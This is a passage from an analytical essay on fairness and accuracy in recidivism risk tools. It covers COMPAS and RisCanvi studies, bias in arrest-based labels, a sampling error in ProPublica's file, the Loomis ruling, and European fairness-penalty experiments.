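| False positive gap, as reported | +2.1 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
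| False positive gap, usual definition | +8.1 | +8.9 | +7.5 |
| False negative gap, usual definition | −15.8 | −21.4 | −17.8 |
| Selection-rate gap | +14.5 | +18.7 | +15.6 |
| Share with no prediction, non-white and white | none | 23% and 22% | 4% and 4% |
| Error rate, non-white and white | 33.0% and 33.2% | 27.9% and 29.0% | 31.0% and 31.9% |

By the usual definitions, averaging left large gaps and the first ensemble widened all of them. Part of the remaining difference from other studies arises because "non-white" includes Hispanic and other defendants as well as Black ones.

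Abstention mainly improved accuracy. The error rates imply that the first ensemble left out people on whom the single models were wrong about half the time. Those who remained had clearer records, which differ more by race. With random forests, the first ensemble made no prediction for 54 per cent of defendants, and the selection-rate gap rose from 13.0 to 24.3 points. Rosenblatt and Witter saw a smaller rise when their models abstained. A court would still have to decide what to do with the people left out.

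Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 splits and trained 1,001 logistic regressions on each, for 100,100 models in all. By their measure, the gaps ran in both directions, with more models unfavourable to non-white defendants. They concluded that the average of these unfair models is essentially fair. But with the base rates implied by their first experiment, the average gap in false positive rates is about 8.5 percentage points by the usual definition. That gap is hard to attribute to chance in training because it is averaged over so many models.

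The warning about relying on one model is still sound. Among 1,010 random forests, the one with the widest false positive gap had an error rate of 36.9 per cent, and the one most unfavourable to white defendants had an error rate of 36.0 per cent. Their gaps are roughly +23 and −1 points when converted using average base rates. A researcher who trained a single forest could have found a severe disparity or almost none, with little difference in accuracy. Self-consistency was nearly identical for white and non-white defendants, so predictions were about equally arbitrary for both groups.

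### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

When several equally accurate models disagree about someone, a court needs a reason to use one prediction over another. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) propose using the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, which Castillo (2026) summarizes as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk".

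They studied RisCanvi, the tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, using records of 17,542 releases. A person counts as a reoffender after returning to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Unlike the COMPAS data, this measure doesn't rely on arrests. They defined the groups by age, sex and nationality, so the study provides no direct evidence about race.

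Singh and Castillo trained simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor. They then searched among models of nearly the same accuracy for those with the smallest gaps in error rates. They found 78, which weighted the risk factors quite differently. Yet two models picked at random made the same prediction for a random person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 did so for nearly 70 per cent of people. Most of the differing predictions were for people close to the threshold.

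Equal accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements across all people is largest when the mistakes are spread evenly among them. Singh and Castillo used this to prove a lower limit on average agreement, which is about 54 per cent for 78 models that are each wrong 35 per cent of the time. The models in the study agreed far more than this because they mostly made the same mistakes.

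Singh and Castillo contrast their result with earlier findings of wide disagreement on COMPAS. The type of model probably explains part of the difference, since Cooper and colleagues' logistic regressions on COMPAS agreed 88 per cent of the time, almost as often as the Catalan models.

The table shows results for the test set, the 1,881 people released in 2019. The last column is the largest difference between any two groups, in percentage points.

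| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 |
| One scoring system, average of ten | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 |
| Lowest risk among the 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 |

Compared with a single scoring system, the lowest-risk rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 77 more reoffenders. Accuracy rose, but a rule that flagged nobody would do as well, because 71 per cent of this group did not reoffend. Balanced accuracy barely changed, so the rule mostly trades false positives for false negatives, and a single model with a higher threshold might achieve much the same. The false positive gap fell from 2.5 to 0.5 points, but this drop is within the variation between the ten scoring systems (standard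 deviation 2.2 points).

Singh and Castillo's legal argument for the rule rests on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant, so it does not depend on higher accuracy. Prisoners rarely see how a score works and so can't point out that an equally good model would have rated them lower. The rule gives them the benefit of that objection automatically. Singh and Castillo accept that the rule reduces public safety and judges different people by different models.

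The result also depends on how many models the pool contains, because adding a model can lower a person's risk under this rule but never raise it. A larger or more varied pool therefore clears more people, though the effect is limited when the models mostly agree. With the decision trees that Cooper and colleagues trained on COMPAS, more than 60 per cent of defendants fell short of the agreement threshold, and the rule would clear all of them. A court that adopted the rule would need to fix the pool in advance and justify its choice of models.

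## What the data and real use can show

Every accuracy and fairness figure on the COMPAS data is calculated by comparing predictions with arrest records. These figures reflect actual offending only to the extent that arrests track offences, and court outcomes only to the extent that judges act on the predictions. ProPublica's two-year file also has an error in how its sample was selected, which inflates the recidivism rate.

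### An arrest is not an offence

The label misses offences that lead to no arrest and counts people whom police arrest without good cause as reoffenders. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that both errors can depend on race, because police patrol some places more heavily than others.

The same problem affects the inputs. Bao and her co-authors quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that she could infer little from a Black man's three past arrests, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. She saw three arrests on a white man's record as a sign of serious trouble. A model that counts prior arrests without regard to race treats the two records as equivalent.

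The label also covers more than a bail decision is supposed to consider. US courts accept few reasons for detaining people before trial, mainly the risk of flight or violent crime. ProPublica's label counts minor offences too, and its two-year window includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed.

### How unequal policing would distort the figures

Suppose that 65 per cent of defendants reoffend in both the Black and white groups, and that police arrest 80 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 60 per cent of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates are then 52 and 39 per cent, as in the COMPAS data. Suppose also that, in both groups, a classifier flags 70 per cent of the people who actually reoffend and 30 per cent of those who don't, and that being flagged doesn't affect whether a reoffender is arrested.

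| Quantity | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Measured false positive rate | 40.8% | 47.0% |
| Measured false negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Measured accuracy | 64.8% | 59.6% |

The measured false positives include reoffenders whom the classifier flagged correctly but police never arrested. More of these reoffenders are white, so a classifier that treats the groups identically appears to be biased against white defendants. Adjusting it to equalize the measured false positive rates would make the actual rates unequal.

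The measured loss of accuracy can also be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each of the two groups, and an adjustment flags 200 more white defendants, 45 per cent of whom have a new arrest on record. Measured accuracy falls by 1 point, because 90 of those 200 predictions now count as correct, down from 110. But if police catch only 60 per cent of white reoffenders, 150 of the 200 really reoffended, and true accuracy rises by 5 points.

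Not every adjustment benefits in this way. If the researcher instead clears 200 Black defendants with a recorded risk of 0.56, measured accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Their true risk is 0.56/0.8, or 0.70, so true accuracy falls by 4 points. If police had missed nobody but a fifth of the arrests in this group were baseless, the true risk would be about 0.45, and clearing these defendants would improve true accuracy.

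Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to Broward County. Corbett-Davies and colleagues placed more trust in arrests for violent crime, but Bao and colleagues cite later work by Fogliato and others that found the chance of arrest for a violent crime still varies with features of the offence, including race. Arrests for drug and traffic offences depend more on where police look, so the distortion could differ in size and even in direction between the general label and the violent one.

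Researchers can ask people about their own offending, which catches some crimes that police miss, or test how much a result changes under different assumptions about errors in the labels. Neither method supplies the true labels for ProPublica's defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, warns that an algorithm's true fairness and accuracy may both differ significantly from the figures measured on biased data.

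### The two-year cut-off error

Barenstein found that ProPublica's file contains 998 reoffenders who should not be in it. The arrest records end on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters applied this cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. They kept anyone who reoffended within two years, even if the assessment was as late as December 2014. Northpointe used the same file for its critique of ProPublica and missed the error too.

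The table compares the original file with Barenstein's correction. Predictions are COMPAS scores above 4, and the last row follows from the recidivism rate.

| Quantity | ProPublica's file | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black and white | 51% and 39% | 43% and 30% |
| Precision | 61% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 69% | 76% |
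| False positive rate, Black and white | 44.8% and 23.5% | 44.8% and 23.5% |
| False negative rate, everyone | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because the correction removes only reoffenders. The false negative rate barely changes, because 62 per cent of the extra reoffenders scored above 4, compared with 63 per cent of the others. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. The fairness measures also still conflict, since the base rates remain about 13 points apart.

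The COMPAS score's accuracy advantage over flagging nobody shrinks from about 10 points on the original file to only 2 on the corrected one. A debiasing method that lowered accuracy by three points would more than erase the remaining advantage. A classifier retrained on corrected data could do better than the score, but it would have less room for improvement than the published figures suggest.

The error also shifts the thresholds of models that researchers train on the file. It multiplies the number of reoffenders, and therefore the odds of reoffending, by 3,251/2,253, or 1.44. A person with a risk of 0.5 in the file has odds of 1/1.44 after the correction, which is a risk of 0.41. A model that flags everyone above 1/2 is therefore effectively using a threshold of 0.41, where small changes affect accuracy more than they would at 1/2. With the density of 1.5 used earlier, raising one group's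 threshold by 0.05 would improve that group's accuracy by 1 point, and lowering it by the same amount would reduce accuracy by 1.7 points. On corrected data, clearing more Black defendants may therefore improve accuracy, while flagging more white defendants reduces it by more than the original file indicates. The policing example favoured the opposite adjustment.

*Code is law*, a study of the same records, also found that COMPAS could flag fewer people. It concludes that COMPAS predictions favour jailing over release, and its proposed correction improved accuracy while reducing bias against Black and young defendants.

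### COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and her co-authors advise researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic test of new fairness methods. Besides the label and the uneven follow-up, they object to the restricted range of scores and the arbitrary cut-off between high and low scores. They also doubt the reliability of the race column. In one study of criminal records, officers described a person's race inconsistently, except for people they had recorded as Black.

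Bao and her co-authors blame publishing habits for the dataset's popularity. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences expect comparisons with earlier methods, and researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, so they choose a free dataset that others have already used. Few of them need to know how bail works to use it. Bao and her co-authors have seen papers treat a high-risk prediction as the good outcome for a defendant because the file codes reoffending as "positive". They recommend well-designed simulations for researchers who only need to show that a method works.

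The advice has had a limited effect. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but keeps COMPAS for a technical comparison with an earlier method tested on it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still uses the data as its real-world case study.

The technical defence is reasonable when comparing two methods trained on the same records. The test shows which one brings the recorded gap closer to its target and how much recorded accuracy it loses. That comparison is valid even if some people are mislabelled, but the mislabelling makes it invalid to tell a court how many extra crimes or wrongful detentions a fairer model would cause.

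### What the Wisconsin court allowed

The best-known ruling on COMPAS concerns sentencing, whereas Broward County mainly uses the scores before trial. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process because its method was a trade secret, it relied on data about groups, and it took gender into account.

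The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider one when:

- diverting a low-risk offender from prison
- assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community
- setting the terms of probation or supervision

A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether community supervision is safe. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The first two limits are hard to separate in practice, since finding that someone cannot be supervised safely is close to deciding to imprison them.

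The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must state that:

- the method is secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its makers designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing

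The warning does not require anyone to measure or reduce a gap in error rates. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

### Whether scores change decisions

John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most pretrial release hearings in Broward County, told ProPublica that he had found the scores helpful when he was new but had not relied on them "in a couple years". People with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, according to the article, which Outlook India republished. This does not show that the scores influenced judges, because people with high scores also tend to have longer criminal records.

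A sudden change of policy gives better evidence because researchers can compare defendants from just before and just after it. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) made this comparison in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent and release without a cash payment rose by 6.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

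Bao and her co-authors note that Kentucky has automatically released defendants scored as low-risk, while most jurisdictions leave the decision to the judge. Some of the studies they review suggest that judges depart from the tool's predictions more often for Black defendants. Across different tools, "high risk" can mean anything from a 10 to a 42 per cent chance of a new arrest.

Narrowing a classifier's gap therefore need not narrow the gap in detention by the same amount. A group's detention rate is:

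detention rate = SR × h + (1 − SR) × l

SR is the selection rate, h is the share of flagged people whom judges detain, and l is the share of unflagged people whom they detain. Suppose judges detain 60 per cent of flagged and 20 per cent of unflagged Black defendants, and 50 per cent of flagged and 15 per cent of unflagged white defendants. With the audit's selection rates, they would detain 43.0 per cent of Black and 26.6 per cent of white defendants. If the classifier instead flagged 45 per cent of each group, those figures would be 38.0 and 30.8 per cent. The selection-rate gap would fall from 24.5 points to zero, but the detention gap only from 16.5 to about 7. If judges ignored the classifier, the detention gap would not change.

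A low risk score also does not lead to release when the judge sets bail the defendant cannot pay. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) lists unaffordable bail and broken release conditions among the main reasons people stay in jail until trial.

Any tool should be compared with judges' unaided decisions, which can themselves be unequal. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate each group's average risk of misconduct before trial. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the release decisions. A classifier with a remaining gap between groups might still improve on those decisions if judges followed it.

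### Thresholds that depend on race

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts how states classify people by race. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors expect separate thresholds to trigger strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the thresholds serve a compelling interest and are narrowly tailored to it. In *Reprogramming Fairness*, Humerick (2020) discusses such corrections as a form of affirmative action in sentencing.

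Loomis does not settle the question. The court accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. But the defendant had not brought an equal protection claim, and the court noted an older US Supreme Court case in which statistics were not enough to justify treating men and women differently. Oklahoma had let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, and the justices rejected its figures on young men's drinking as "loose-fitting generalities".

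Racial thresholds are also harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because they usually lower measured accuracy. A state could reply that the arrest records are biased. In the policing example, a single threshold of 1/2 on true offending corresponds to recorded risks of 0.40 for Black defendants and 0.30 for white defendants, so using different thresholds on recorded risk would treat equally risky people alike. But the state would need good evidence of how often police catch offenders in each group.

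Methods that use race only in training, such as adversarial training or reweighing without race as an input, give two defendants with the same record the same prediction. This avoids the most direct objection, but a challenger could still argue that the designer chose the model for its racial effects, so these methods are not clearly safe.

### Recidivism data from other places

The experiments on COMPAS often found a large gain in fairness for a small loss of accuracy. A recent European study of gender found a larger loss. Chatzistamatis, Tsekouras and colleagues (2026), in *A Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Model for Recidivism Prediction*, trained a small neural network on prison data from three countries and added a penalty for unequal error rates between men and women:

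loss = prediction loss + α × [(false positive gap)² + (false negative gap)²]

They raised α until the fairness term stopped improving much, and trained each model 100 times from different starting points. The Greek and Portuguese data have two labels: whether a person returned to prison within three years, and whether they returned at any time.

| Country | People | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
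| Bulgaria | 4,940 | 75.5 → 67.9 |
| Greece | 12,422 | 70.1 → 67.1 and 73.5 → 68.9 |
| Portugal | 4,418 | 86.3 → 78.5 and 91.1 → 84.7 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. The gaps narrowed substantially in the study's plots, but in eight of ten comparisons the difference between men and women was still statistically significant. These tests provide little evidence about other prisoners, because the 100 runs differed only in their starting points.

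The large losses are consistent with the square law. The researchers pushed the penalty close to its limit and reported one final strength for each country, so the results leave out the early part of the curve, where making the classifier fairer should reduce accuracy least. The penalty may also have targeted the wrong quantity. As printed, its formula divides false positives by everyone in the group, the same fault as in Cooper and colleagues' tables. If 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men reoffend, and false positives make up 12 per cent of each group, the penalty is zero even though the false positive rates, which count only people who did not reoffend, are 15 and 20 per cent. The same problem affects false negatives.

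The starting gap was also unusual because, in all three datasets, the original models had higher false positive rates for women, who reoffended less often than men. On COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate. Different base rates alone would not produce the European pattern, so a model that estimated women's risk better might have narrowed the gap without losing accuracy.

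Two of the datasets are also weak evidence about reoffending. The Bulgarian label is an official risk rating, so a model that predicts it well reproduces officials' judgments. The Portuguese records are synthetic, generated from public statistics and the Greek data. The Greek dataset is the only one with real records of people returning to prison, and it had the smallest losses, 3.0 and 4.6 points.

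In Catalonia, reweighing narrowed an already small gap by little more than a point and lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Results from the United States are more favourable. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost*, used a separate set of Broward County cases from 2013 to 2016 and found that data on defendants' neighbourhoods barely improved prediction but substantially widened racial and economic gaps in false positive rates. Leaving those data out would therefore reduce the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. Circo and Wheeler (2025), in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, describe an entry that ranked highly in a US National Institute of Justice forecasting competition, both on accuracy and on a score that accounted for racial differences in false positive rates. This shows that the two goals are compatible, but not how much accuracy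 the team gave up to achieve both.
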